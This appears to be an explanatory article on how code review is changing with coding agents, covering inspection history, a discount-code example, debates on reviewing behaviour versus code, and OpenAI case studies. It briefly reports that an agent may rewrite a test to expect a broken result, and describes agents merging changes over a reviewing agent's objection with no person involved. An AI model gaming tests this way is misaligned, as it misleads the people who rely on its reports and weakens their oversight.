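# Reviewing what coding agents build: from reading code to checking the running product, and whether human review keeps up

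## What it means to review a software change

Reviewing a software change means that someone other than its author examines it, usually before it becomes part of the product. The reviewer traditionally reads the source code, the text that programmers write and computers carry out. This practice is under strain from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run programs and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck because AI writes code faster than people can review it. Some developers now want people to read less of the code and focus on what the finished product does. Evidence is needed to judge how far review is moving that way and whether people can keep up with agents by either method.

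A reviewer can judge a software change by reading it (code review) or by running the product and observing what it does (behaviour review).

### How a change reaches the product

A software team keeps its source code in a repository, which holds the current files and their earlier versions. To change something, a developer or an agent working for one first makes a branch, a separate line of work where edits affect nobody else. The author then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. (GitHub is a website where teams store repositories and discuss changes.) Merging adds the changes to the main version, from which the team builds what its customers use.

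Reviewers see the change as a diff, a line-by-line display of what it adds and removes. A minus sign marks a line that goes out and a plus sign a line that comes in:

```
  total = basket.subtotal()
- charge(customer, total)
+ discount = total * code.percent / 100
+ charge(customer, total - discount)
```

The old program charged the customer the full total, and the new one subtracts a percentage first. A reader cannot tell from these lines alone where `code` comes from, whether it has expired, or how the program handles fractions of a cent.

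A pull request usually also carries the results of automated tests, small programs that run some part of the product and compare the outcome with the one their author expected. A unit test checks a single piece, such as the calculation above. An end-to-end test runs the whole working system through a user flow, the steps a user takes to complete a task such as paying for an order. GitHub displays the results on a page next to the diff, and a team can require passing tests and a colleague's approval before merging. GitHub's *Pull requests* also describes a tab for the findings of automated review, such as alerts from programs that scan code for weaknesses. In the context of coding agents, an automated reviewer is an AI system that reads changes and comments on them before they are merged.

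Reviewers also have to check the tests. *What to look for in a code review*, Advinans' copy of a guide by Google's engineers, says a person must make sure that a test would fail if the code broke, because tests do not test themselves. This matters more when one agent writes both the code and its tests, since the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

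Formal review began as a meeting. Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described an IBM procedure in which four people went through a program together: its designer, the programmer who coded it, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. After an overview, each participant studied the material alone. At the meeting a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the program piece by piece while the others looked for errors. The moderator noted each error and moved on, because Fagan didn't want the group to look for solutions during the meeting. The author then reworked the code, and the moderator followed up until every issue was resolved.

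Fagan put the pace of a code inspection at about 150 lines an hour and advised at most two sessions a day, each no longer than two hours, because teams found fewer errors as they tired. At that pace, four people could inspect about 600 lines a day, not counting preparation. One complete inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours. These are early estimates of reviewer capacity, the number of changes a person can check properly in a given time.

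Inspections found most of the errors in two cases Fagan reported. In the first, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors that came up during development, before anyone tested the program on a machine. In the second, at the insurer Aetna, inspections of a program of 4,439 statements found 82% of the known errors. Testing found the rest, and no more appeared in six months of use. Both are single cases reported by the method's advocate, who warned that IBM's results would not represent every situation.

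In *Party of One for Code Review!*, Kent Beck recalls that hardly anyone did inspections as Fagan described them, and that teams instead adopted the looser habit of asking a colleague to look at a change before merging it. Open-source projects had a stronger reason to review changes, since maintainers often did not know the people who sent them code.

According to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), most large open-source projects reviewed changes by email until the late 2000s. They were followed by dedicated tools that display the diff and attach discussion to particular lines, and pull requests work in much the same way. The paper's data on nine million changes reviewed at Google between 2014 and 2016 show how light the practice had become. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours. Developers spent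 an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

A light review process is also easy to go through without thinking. Beck admits he has approved changes he didn't have time to understand, and says the problem predates AI.

### What reviewers were looking for

Finding defects is the main reason developers give for reviewing code. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared that reason with the comments reviewers wrote at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions into nine categories. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of both programmers and managers, but only 78 comments (14%) concerned defects, making this the fourth most common category. The most common, at 29%, was improvements that didn't change the program's behaviour,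 such as making code more readable or deleting unused parts. Questions and answers about what a change meant came second. Most of the defect comments dealt with small logic errors, and five dealt with security.

The 14% is the share of review comments that were about defects, not the share of defects that reviewers caught. A team with that share of comments about defects could have caught most of its defects or hardly any. The figure therefore does not contradict Fagan, who compared errors found with errors known. It also comes from a single company.

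Other researchers found a similar imbalance when they counted only problems and left out questions. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews. Three quarters had no effect on the software's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or change. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, found the same 75 to 25 ratio in more than 1,400 changes that programmers made to code under review in two open-source projects. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 engineers about a change they had recently submitted, and two said that the reviewer's comments had found a bug.

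Bacchelli and Bird argue that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and that reviewers often lack it. In their survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. To understand a change better, reviewers read the author's description, emailed the author or talked to them in person, and sometimes tried to run the changed code. Checking how a change behaved was therefore already part of review in 2013, as an aid to reading the code.

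Review also spread knowledge. All but one of the Microsoft interviewees mentioned this, though the interviewers didn't ask about it. Some authors of changes added a whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone would hear about the change. According to Sadowski and colleagues, one of Google's first employees introduced review there mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand. In the code review chapter of Google's book on software engineering, that benefit still ranks above checking correctness.

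Reviewers have endorsed checking the design of a change more often than they have done it. Google's guide says to examine overall design first, but only six of the 78 defect comments at Microsoft concerned high-level issues. This may be changing. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked in 2026, 71% said that their reviewing had shifted toward matters such as design and intent.

Review also establishes who is accountable for a change. Google requires another engineer to agree to nearly every change and an owner of that part of the code to approve it, though one person often fills both roles. Managers at Microsoft wanted to prevent anyone from changing a product in secret. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) expects line-by-line reading to disappear for much code but insists that a person must still decide what ships and answer for it. Osmani helps build a tool that writes code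 and admits to not being neutral. Newman and colleagues note that OWASP, which publishes security guidance, and Debian, a free operating system, require human review of every pull request, partly so that a human remains responsible. A person who only runs the product can take on that responsibility but will learn little about how the code works, and the next person to change the code may need that knowledge.

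### One change to a shop

To see how reading code differs from running it, suppose a shop sells through a website, an iOS app, an Android app and a public API, which other companies' programs use to place orders. The owner asks a coding agent to add discount codes to the checkout. The agent edits the shop's server, the website and both apps, writes some tests and opens a pull request.

A reader of the diff can see how the program calculates the discount and which requests the server accepts, and from whom. A reader who knows some of the older code can also see whether the agent duplicated something the shop already had. But the diff doesn't show how the checkout will look to a customer. Whether the new field fits on a small phone, for example, depends on the screen, the customer's font size and layout code that the diff may not include. In the guide that Advinans copied, Google's engineers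 recommend that reviewers try out a change that users will notice, or ask its developer for a demonstration.

Trying out the change takes several kinds of check. A person or a test has to complete the user flow with a discount code. In a visual check, a person, a program that compares pixels, or an AI model compares what the screen shows with what it should show. An API conformance check tests whether the program answers requests from other programs as its published interface specifies. A cross-platform check tests whether the feature behaves the same on the website, iOS and Android.

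Suppose that the agent's change contains six defects:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Does reading the diff reveal it? | Does running the product reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken payment step | The payment service rejects any order that has a discount | Sometimes, if the reader knows what the service accepts | Yes: an end-to-end test that pays with a code |
| Overlapping button | On small phones the code field covers the "Pay" button | Rarely | Yes: a visual check at that screen size |
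| Wrong API error code | For an expired discount code, the API reports a server fault instead of the "invalid request" error it promises | Yes, with the published interface at hand | Yes: an API conformance test that sends an expired code |
| Android rounding difference | The Android app shows $10.80 where the others show $10.79 | Rarely | Yes: a cross-platform comparison, with the right price |
| Missing permission check | Any customer can create new codes through the API | Yes, if the reader looks for what is absent | Only if the tester tries it as an ordinary customer |
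| Duplicated logic | The server, the website and each app contain their own copy of the discount calculation | Yes | No |

Several of the entries under "running" depend on what the tester thinks to try. The rounding difference, for example, appears only with some basket totals. A 15% discount on $12.70 is $1.905. The server rounds the half cent up and subtracts $1.91, while the Android app rounds half cents to the nearest even cent and subtracts $1.90. Both conventions are common, so neither line of code looks wrong to a reader. A test with a $20.00 basket passes on every platform because the discount is exactly $3.00.

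Some automated tests can also miss the overlap because they find the "Pay" button in the app's internal structure and trigger it directly. Such a test completes the purchase, although a customer's finger would land on the code field. This is a false pass, which means the test passes a defective change.

Without the permission check, every honest purchase still goes through, so a tester will notice the fault only by trying what a thief or a curious customer might try. Timing faults are even harder to find. If two customers redeem a single-use code at the same instant, the shop may accept it twice, and a tester could run the checkout all day without triggering the fault. Google's engineers write in their guide that such faults are very hard to detect by running a program, and they ask both the author and the reviewer to think them through.

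Duplicated logic is the only defect in the table that running the software cannot reveal. Mäntylä and Lassenius class duplicate code as a structural problem, a type that makes software harder to change and that testing cannot detect. In the shop, the duplication also causes the rounding error that makes the price wrong by a cent, because the Android app calculates the price itself instead of taking it from the server. A reader who objects to the four copies and has the agent keep only the server's will remove the rounding error without noticing it. If a tester reports the wrong price instead, the agent may correct only the Android copy, leaving four copies that the next change could make inconsistent again.

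## The argument for checking the product instead of the code

Reading the diff and running the product each reveal defects in the shop's discount codes that the other misses, so a team with unlimited time would do both. The argument for checking the product is about teams that have to choose:

1. Agents write code faster than people can read it.
2. As models improve, their code contains fewer faults that a reader can see in a diff.
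3. Many of the faults that cause failures in production, meaning in the live product, look fine in the diff.
4. Therefore a reviewer's attention does more good when it goes to what the product does.

People who accept most of this still disagree about what should take the place of reading.

### Who holds which version

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, makes the most sweeping case in *The End of Code Review*. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost than people, and that mandatory human review is no longer worthwhile for most routine changes. He calls the usual compromise, in which agents write the code and people must review it, a "dead end". Reviewers struggle to see subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. The review queue also grows as agents write more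 code, which leaves less time for each change. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code instead. A person would read a summary of the agents' conclusions and step in when the agents are unsure or the stakes are high.

Monperrus draws on earlier studies and ran no new experiment. He says review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours, though the average in the Google study he cites is 8% of a 40-hour week. More seriously, he claims that agents already serve every purpose of review, but this depends on whether they find more defects than human reviewers do, which he lists as an open question.

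Ankit Jain runs Aviator, a company that sells tools for checking agents' code. Jain, in *How to Kill the Code Review*, says that people cannot read this much code and that an AI reviewer is just another agent with the same blind spots. He proposes five layers of protection, each of which may catch what the others miss:

- Several agents attempt the same task, and the team keeps the best result.
- Tests and other fixed checks give a pass or a fail.
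- People write acceptance criteria, which state what the change must do, before the agent starts.
- The agent can touch only the files it needs, and changes to sensitive parts such as login code go to a person.
- A separate agent tries to break the result.

Jain looks ahead to a rule that the software company StrongDM already applies, under which people neither write nor review code.

Jain has since revised the proposal several times. Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong* describes a trial in which a team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification with 65 acceptance criteria. An agent wrote about 6,000 lines of code from the specification, and a second agent checked the criteria in six minutes. The second agent reported that 60 passed, four failed and one partly passed. Jain doesn't say whether anyone confirmed the 60 passes, so the trial shows that the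 check was fast but not that it was accurate. He also concedes that nobody has settled who is accountable when an agent's change breaks something. His favorite comment came from a reader who had stopped reviewing code but was "user-testing my software 10x more".

In his conference talk *How to Kill the Code Review* (2026), which has the same title as the essay, Jain admits that the five layers left out how review helps a team share knowledge and agree on a design. He says a specification is never complete, because developers keep making decisions while the agent works. He would save their conversation with the agent, turn those decisions into acceptance criteria and run the product against them. To check a new payment form, an agent would fill it in and take screenshots, and the team would compare the database before and after. People would then review the intent of the change alongside its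 observed behaviour. Of Jain's versions, this is the closest to the argument above. In Aviator's *How long before we stop reading the code?* (2026), he denies telling anyone to skip reading code and closes by advising teams not to kill code review.

Osmani, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, once told developers to review every generated line. He now expects every industry to stop reading most of its code line by line once it has another good reason to trust the code, with a person still deciding what ships. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, he says how quickly this happens depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss.

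Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that the amount of review should depend on how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will be used and how many people need to understand it. One of his examples is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reviewing code and instead puts his effort into detailed plans and an automated check before merging. Osmani finds this rational for a solo developer, but warns that a team with many users would have more failures if it copied the method.

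### Evidence for the premises

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that 31.3% more pull requests merged without review when organisations used AI most than when they used it least. Jain said in his talk that over 30% of changes now merge without review, a claim the talk's published notes trace to this finding and correct. The figure is a relative increase, from 100 unreviewed changes to 131, for example, and doesn't show what share of all changes goes unreviewed. A growing volume of code is also not in itself a reason to check the running product instead, because trying out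 a change takes a person's time too.

Monperrus cites SWE-bench, a test made of real problem reports from open-source projects, as evidence that better models leave fewer visible faults. Agents went from solving under 2% of its tasks to more than 80%. But a solution counts if it passes the project's tests, so the score doesn't measure what a careful reader would have found in the code. Osmani cites a CodeRabbit study of 470 pull requests, which found about 1.7 times as many problems in changes written with AI as in changes written by people alone. CodeRabbit sells an automated reviewer. The study dates from December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

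The claim is also ambiguous, because a reader may see fewer faults either when the code has fewer or when the faults are harder to spot. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, warns that people trust automated systems too readily. They accept wrong suggestions, such as a duplicated routine, and overlook what the system left out, such as a test. If that is why readers see fewer faults, reading the code has become less useful without the code becoming safer.

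The claim that production failures look fine in the diff is largely Osmani's guess. Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Osmani infers that most of these bugs got past careful people, probably because the code looked right. But all of these bugs escaped review, so they can't be used to estimate how many bugs review stopped. And if an automated reviewer could find about a third of them by reading, those bugs were visible in the code, which is at least as good a reason to read code better as to read it less.

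### Why an agent is not a compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and hardly any programmers read the result. Some developers see coding agents as the next step, in which people write instructions in English and stop reading the source code too.

The security company Trail of Bits objects in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that a compiler is predictable and preserves the meaning of the program it translates, while a language model guarantees neither. Osmani says that nobody can certify an agent the way engineers certified older code generators, because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar doesn't find this objection persuasive, because engineers routinely build on unreliable components.

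In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Vando gives a better reason to reject the comparison. Even if a model always produced the same code from the same request, developers would still have to check it. A programmer can show that a compiler got something wrong because a programming language has a defined meaning, which a request in English lacks. For example, "Add discount codes to the checkout" doesn't specify how to round half a cent, so rounding up and rounding down both satisfy the request.

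Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, adds that a production compiler is the product of a software community as well as code. Many projects have already relied on the same compiler, while a change an agent has just written has no such history.

A team may still be able to leave code unread, but it then needs some other precise statement of what the code should do. The shop's published API provides one for requests from other programs, and acceptance criteria can provide one elsewhere. A reader of Jain's essay objected that a full specification is harder to write than the code. Jain replied that it needs no more detail than an ordinary work ticket, but a ticket that short would probably leave the rounding unspecified.

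### What running the product leaves out

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The shop's rounding fault, for example, is easy to miss in testing. With a 15% discount, the two ways of rounding disagree on only one basket total in forty ($0.30, $0.70, $1.10 and so on). If a tester tries 20 totals at random, the chance that none reveals the fault is (39/40)²⁰, or about 60%. Someone reading the code would probably miss the fault too, so the limits of testing aren't always a reason to read the code instead.

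Reading code also spreads understanding through a team. Brian Houck of DX, a company that studies developer productivity, worries that teams will lose this if they automate review. Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, replies in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that a finished change is a poor place to start teaching people about the system. Laycock would have colleagues design and program together from the start, then review code only in exceptional cases, such as a change to security or one that the team feels unsure about. This would preserve understanding, but having two people work on one task would use up some of the time that agents save. Monperrus would have agents write explanations on demand, though he accepts that a team could lose the informal conversations through which people learn from each other.

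Over time, people who stop writing code may also get worse at judging it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students worked on programming tasks with AI and 26 without. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those without AI could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 48% of those with it. At a later quiz, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

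Evidence on learning is more mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 participants, whose scores on tests without AI rose after they had used an assistant. In both experiments, people who used AI to understand the material did better than people who had it do the work. But the participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. All three experiments measured memory or test scores, and none tested whether people could find a defect in someone else's change, so a loss of reviewing skill is plausible but unproven.

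### Where practitioners disagree

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studthe wider debate. The researchers collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, kept those from 2025 and 2026 that dealt with code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100. Language models labelled the ideas in each document and attached quotations. The researchers used these labels to build a map of causes and effects, with 26 factors, such as a reviewer's workload and skill, and 67 links between them.

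The 3,100 "opinions" are documents, not people, and the researchers didn't count how many supported each side. The study therefore can't show whether most practitioners want to stop reading code, but it does show what they disagree about. Three of the 67 links are contested. Two are about how automated review affects the quality and security of code. Some writers say it catches real defects, while others say it misses serious ones, such as timing faults, and creates false confidence. The third is about whether rules on human review slow a team down. Agarwal and colleagues think this depends on whether the rules cover every change or only the risky ones.

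Most accounts of what has gone wrong begin with the volume of code. Overloaded reviewers skim, or lose the motivation to do the job well. Writers also blame the polish of agents' code, which makes reviewers less wary, and the lack of an author who can explain the reasons for it. One document describes judging software by its results: "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." Drawing on such accounts, the researchers propose that a team that concentrates on intent and design can end up with code that nobody understands, even if its reviewers are careful. They call this comprehension debt, and they also describe a vicious circle in which people learn less from shallow reviews and so become worse reviewers.

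The sample leans towards vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the documents. The researchers present their map as a theory for others to test.

They also looked at 2,860 public repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written changes. Developers in these projects were therefore not giving up on review as agents became more common, but these figures don't measure how carefully they read the changes. In an average project, 40% of the agent-written changes were looked at only by the person who had submitted them, compared with 22% of the human-written changes.

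### When reading a change pays

The choice between reading and skipping a change depends on four quantities. Once a team has checked a change's behaviour, reading the code as well pays when

m × r × L > c

Here *m* is the chance that the change contains a defect that the behaviour checks miss, and *r* is the chance that reading finds such a defect. *L* is the loss if the defect reaches customers, and *c* is the cost of reading. The left side is the average loss that reading prevents.

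Suppose reading a change costs $50 and finds 30% of the defects that the behaviour checks miss. The table shows what reading saves on average if 2% of changes contain such a defect, and what it saves if better models reduce that to 0.5%. The numbers are illustrative.

| Loss if the defect reaches customers | Average saving at m = 2% | Average saving at m = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $30: skip | $7.50: skip |
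| $50,000 | $300: read | $75: read |

With better models, reading a change is worthwhile only when the potential loss is at least about $33,300, up from about $8,300. The team can then skip reading many more changes, but it should still read those that could do the most damage.

The rule compares the benefit of reading a change with the cost of reading it, but doesn't show that an unread change is safe. Suppose polished code halves the reader's chance of finding a defect, to 15%. With *m* at 0.5%, reading a change that could lose $50,000 now saves an average of only $37.50, so under the rule the team would skip it. The unread change still carries an average loss of $250. The team would do better to improve its behaviour checks or limit the damage, for example by releasing the change to a few customers first.

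Teams will find *m* the hardest number to estimate, because they learn about missed defects only later, if at all. It also varies with the kind of change. An ordinary test purchase would reveal a broken payment step in the shop but not a missing permission check, so changes to permissions deserve more reading. Large changes take longer to read, and Jain cites Microsoft research on 1.5 million review comments that found a smaller share of useful comments on larger changes.

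The rule also leaves out what the reader learns. If a team values that at $20 per change, the net cost of reading is $30. At *m* = 2%, reading then breaks even for a change that could cause a $5,000 loss.

Some large companies already sort changes by risk. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Uber has a tool that estimates the risk of each change and flags the risky ones for reviewers. Meta's system, RADAR, uses automated checks to approve selected changes of low to medium risk and sends riskier ones to people. DX's *what are code reviews even for* reports that RADAR has approved and merged more than 331,000 changes, with about a third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. But Meta chose these changes because they were less risky, so they should have caused fewer problems anyway. The comparison doesn't show how many more defects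 human reviewers would have caught.

Developers can also misjudge which changes are risky. Changes to tests, for example, can look safer than they are because customers never use the tests. In the public repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, projects that merged some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than the rest of the code, because an agent that has broken a feature may rewrite the test to expect the broken result. The test then passes even though the feature is broken. He also recommends mutation testing, in which a tool introduces faults into the code to see whether any test fails.

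## Two OpenAI products: people test the app, then agents drive it

A team that reads less code needs a dependable way to check behaviour. Two teams at OpenAI, both using the company's coding agent, Codex, did this differently. The engineers who built Sora for Android had to test the app themselves because Codex couldn't see it run. Another team, working on an internal desktop app, set Codex up to start the app, click through it and film the result.

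### An Android app modelled on an iPhone app

Sora was an app that turned a short written prompt into a video. OpenAI released it for the iPhone first, and at the start of October 2025 it had only a small internal prototype for Android. *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025) describes how four engineers built the Android version between October 8 and November 5. OpenAI's employees had a working build after 18 days, and the app launched publicly ten days later. Hum and Marsan, who both work at OpenAI, estimate that Codex wrote 85% of the project.

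They put the app's crash-free rate at 99.9%, so about one session or one user in a thousand had a crash, depending on how they counted. That is a good result, but it only measures crashes. A checkout with all six of the shop's discount-code defects could still score 100%, because none of them need cause a crash. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, less than six months after the Android launch, so nobody will learn how the code would have held up over years of changes.

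The iPhone app served as the specification, and it settled details that a request in English would leave open. The team put the code of the iPhone app, the servers and the new Android app where Codex could read all three. An engineer would ask Codex to read how the iPhone app handled a feature and then propose a plan for the same behaviour on Android. The two apps were written in different programming languages, Swift for iPhone and Kotlin for Android, but they shared the same data, server requests and rules for valid input, which Codex translated well. Hum and Marsan joke that Codex had become their equivalent of React Native or Flutter, frameworks that companies often use to run one set of code on both systems instead of building an app twice.

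The team also tried to get the whole app from a single prompt: "Build the Sora Android app based on the iOS code. Go." The result technically worked but was poor to use, and the engineers soon gave up on it. Hum and Marsan call the code unreliable, because Codex had no clear understanding of the user flows, the data or the requests that the servers accept. They add that merging thousands of lines at once is risky even without an agent. The complete iPhone code was not enough of a specification, because it showed what each feature did but not how this team wanted an Android app organised.

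So the engineers themselves designed the app's structure, wrote the login and basic networking code, and built a few complete features as examples for Codex to follow. For any change that wasn't trivial, they had Codex explain how the existing code worked, corrected the explanation, and settled on a written plan before Codex wrote any code. Reviewers could then compare the code with the plan, which Hum and Marsan found easier than reading a diff without context.

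The Sora team kept reading code, so its success is not an argument for stopping. Left alone, Codex tended to add unnecessary components and to put logic in the part of the app that draws the screen. Someone testing the app wouldn't notice either problem. Because Codex wrote most of the code, the engineers had more time to read pull requests carefully and to try out the app.

Only people could try out the Sora app. Codex readily wrote unit tests, which were not all deep but had broad coverage and helped catch changes that broke existing features. But it couldn't open the app on a phone, so it couldn't notice when scrolling felt wrong or a flow was confusing. With several sessions running at once, on playback, search and error handling for example, the engineers always had something waiting for review. Hum and Marsan compare this with Brooks's law, the rule of thumb that adding people to a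 late software project makes it later because everyone spends more time coordinating. Adding agents also meant more coordination, since every session needed decisions and feedback from the same four people.

### Checking one feature on two systems

The same logic can still behave differently on Android because the operating system affects much of what a user experiences. Suppose someone types a long prompt into a video app and then turns the phone sideways. An iPhone app normally keeps the screen in memory and redraws it in the new shape. Android by default destroys the screen and builds a new one, so the app has to save the text and put it back. A faithful translation of the iPhone code may lack that step because the original never needed it. The prompt would then disappear, even though a reviewer comparing the two versions line by line would find nothing missing.

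A cross-platform check therefore has to cover more than the logic. For an app like Sora it might look like this:

| What to check | What should be the same | What may differ | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Which prompts the app accepts and who can see a video | Nothing | Give both apps the same input and compare the requests they send and the results |
| Gestures | There is a way back from every screen | iPhone apps provide their own back button or swipe, while Android has a back gesture for the whole system | Go back from every screen, including halfway through a task |
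| Layout | Every text is readable and every button within reach | Sizes, spacing and standard controls | Take screenshots on small, large and folding phones, and with large text |
| Lifecycle (how the system starts, pauses and closes an app) | Drafts and unfinished uploads survive an interruption | How the app saves and restores them | Turn the phone, switch apps, let the system close the app, then return |

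The iPhone app shows how the logic should behave, so a program can compare the Android app's logic against it. For gestures, layout and lifecycle, somebody has to decide what is right on Android. Comparing screenshots of the two apps pixel by pixel would be useless because nearly every screen should look slightly different.

On a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, an app has about 16.7 milliseconds to draw each image. If it takes longer, a scrolling list stutters, and a tool can count the late images. But a smooth list can still run on too far after a flick of the thumb, and the Sora engineers had to judge problems like that by hand. Hum and Marsan don't report how many phones they tried or how many defects they found, so it's unclear how well this manual testing worked.

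### A product with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a stricter experiment at OpenAI. In late August 2025, a team that began with three engineers started an empty repository with a rule that nobody could write code by hand. Codex wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and its release tools. The engineers wrote prompts and worked on the "harness", the set of tools, instructions and automatic checks around an agent. Their product was itself an agent, a desktop app that helps OpenAI's employees with non-programming work such as analysing business data.

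Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The team had grown to seven, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the app. Lopopolo's line count includes documentation as well as program code. In the interview *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, he estimates that the text files hold about 250,000 lines and links them to the many prompts that an app made of agents needs.

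People could review a pull request but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own change, asked other agents to review it, answered their comments and revised the code until they were satisfied. It could then merge the change itself.

The team arrived at this arrangement because human reviewers couldn't keep up. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), an interview with Lopopolo, the team's output outgrew its capacity to review when the third engineer joined. In a conference talk transcribed in YouTLDR's *Harness Engineering* (2026), Lopopolo said the pull requests were large and stayed open while waiting for a human reviewer. The longer one stayed open, the more likely another change would touch the same lines, and somebody then had to reconcile the two.

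In *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a Latent Space interview published in April 2026, Lopopolo recalls that the agent writing the code gave in to every comment from the reviewing agents, so some changes were never finished. The team told the reviewing agents to favour merging and allowed the writing agent to postpone or reject their comments. This kept changes moving, but it also let a change merge over a reviewer's objection with no person involved.

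The team relied less on human code review, but human attention still limited its work. As the amount of code grew, Lopopolo writes, the bottleneck became "human QA [quality assurance] capacity", the time people had to test the product. This suggests that having people check the app's behaviour doesn't solve the problem of too much code to read. Somebody has to start the app, go through the flow and look at the result, and when agents produce several changes per engineer every day, there are too many flows to test as well.

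### How Codex drives the app

The team responded by having Codex do the testing. Suppose the engineers at the shop from the earlier example had the same tools, and a customer reported that the "Pay" button did nothing on a small phone.

1. **Start a separate copy.** The agent makes a worktree, which is a second working copy of the repository, and starts the shop from it. Each change gets its own running copy, so one agent's half-finished work can't disturb another agent's test.
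2. **Take control of the browser.** The agent connects through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface by which programs can inspect and operate the Chrome browser. It opens the checkout at the width of a small phone and enters a discount code.
3. **Record the state of the page.** The agent takes a snapshot of the page's structure, which lists its fields and buttons, and a screenshot. The snapshot contains a working "Pay" button, and the screenshot shows the code field lying on top of it.
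4. **Reproduce the fault.** The agent clicks where a customer would tap and records a video in which no payment goes through.
5. **Query the logs.** The agent searches the records that the running copy keeps of its own activity. They contain no payment request, so the fault lies in the page and not in the payment service.
6. **Fix and repeat.** The agent changes the layout, restarts the shop and goes through the same steps until the order succeeds. It records a second video.
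7. **Submit the change.** The agent opens a pull request, responds to comments and repairs any failed build. It merges the change, or asks a person if the decision calls for judgment.

Lopopolo reports that by February 2026, Codex could go through a sequence like this from a single prompt. He warns that this ability depends on how the team built its repository and tools, and that others shouldn't expect the same without a similar investment.

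The first video shows that the agent's steps trigger the fault, just as a good test has to fail when the code is broken. If the agent filmed only a successful purchase, a reviewer couldn't tell whether it had fixed anything. Even together, the two videos show only one flow at one screen width, so the code field might still cover the button when the customer uses large text.

An agent that reads only the page structure could press the covered "Pay" button directly, producing a false pass. Screenshots show the overlap, but at the time models read images less reliably than text. Lopopolo told Latent Space that models don't perceive a screen as people do, and that his team also turned images of the screen into text to help Codex follow the layout.

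Logs and timings let the agent check things that pictures don't show. Each running copy had its own store of logs, measurements and traces (records of how long each step of a request takes). Codex could search the store with the same query languages engineers use on live systems, and the team deleted it when the task was done. An engineer could therefore ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, or for no step in four important user flows to take longer than two seconds, and Codex could measure whether it had succeeded. Lopopolo says setting up this part took him about half an afternoon.

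The team kept as much of the app's logic as possible out of the user interface, so that Codex could test it without the screen by sending requests straight to the underlying program and looking in the database for the results. In the shop, an agent could test the discount calculation this way with hundreds of basket totals in the time it takes to click through one checkout. It would need the browser only to check what the customer sees.

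The Sora team had none of this, although the two projects overlapped in the autumn of 2025. The kind of app is probably part of the reason. OpenAI's desktop app uses Electron, a framework that builds desktop programs on Chrome's browser engine, so tools for controlling a browser also work on it. To drive an Android app, an agent needs different tools and either a connected phone or a program that simulates one. The Sora engineers also had only four weeks.

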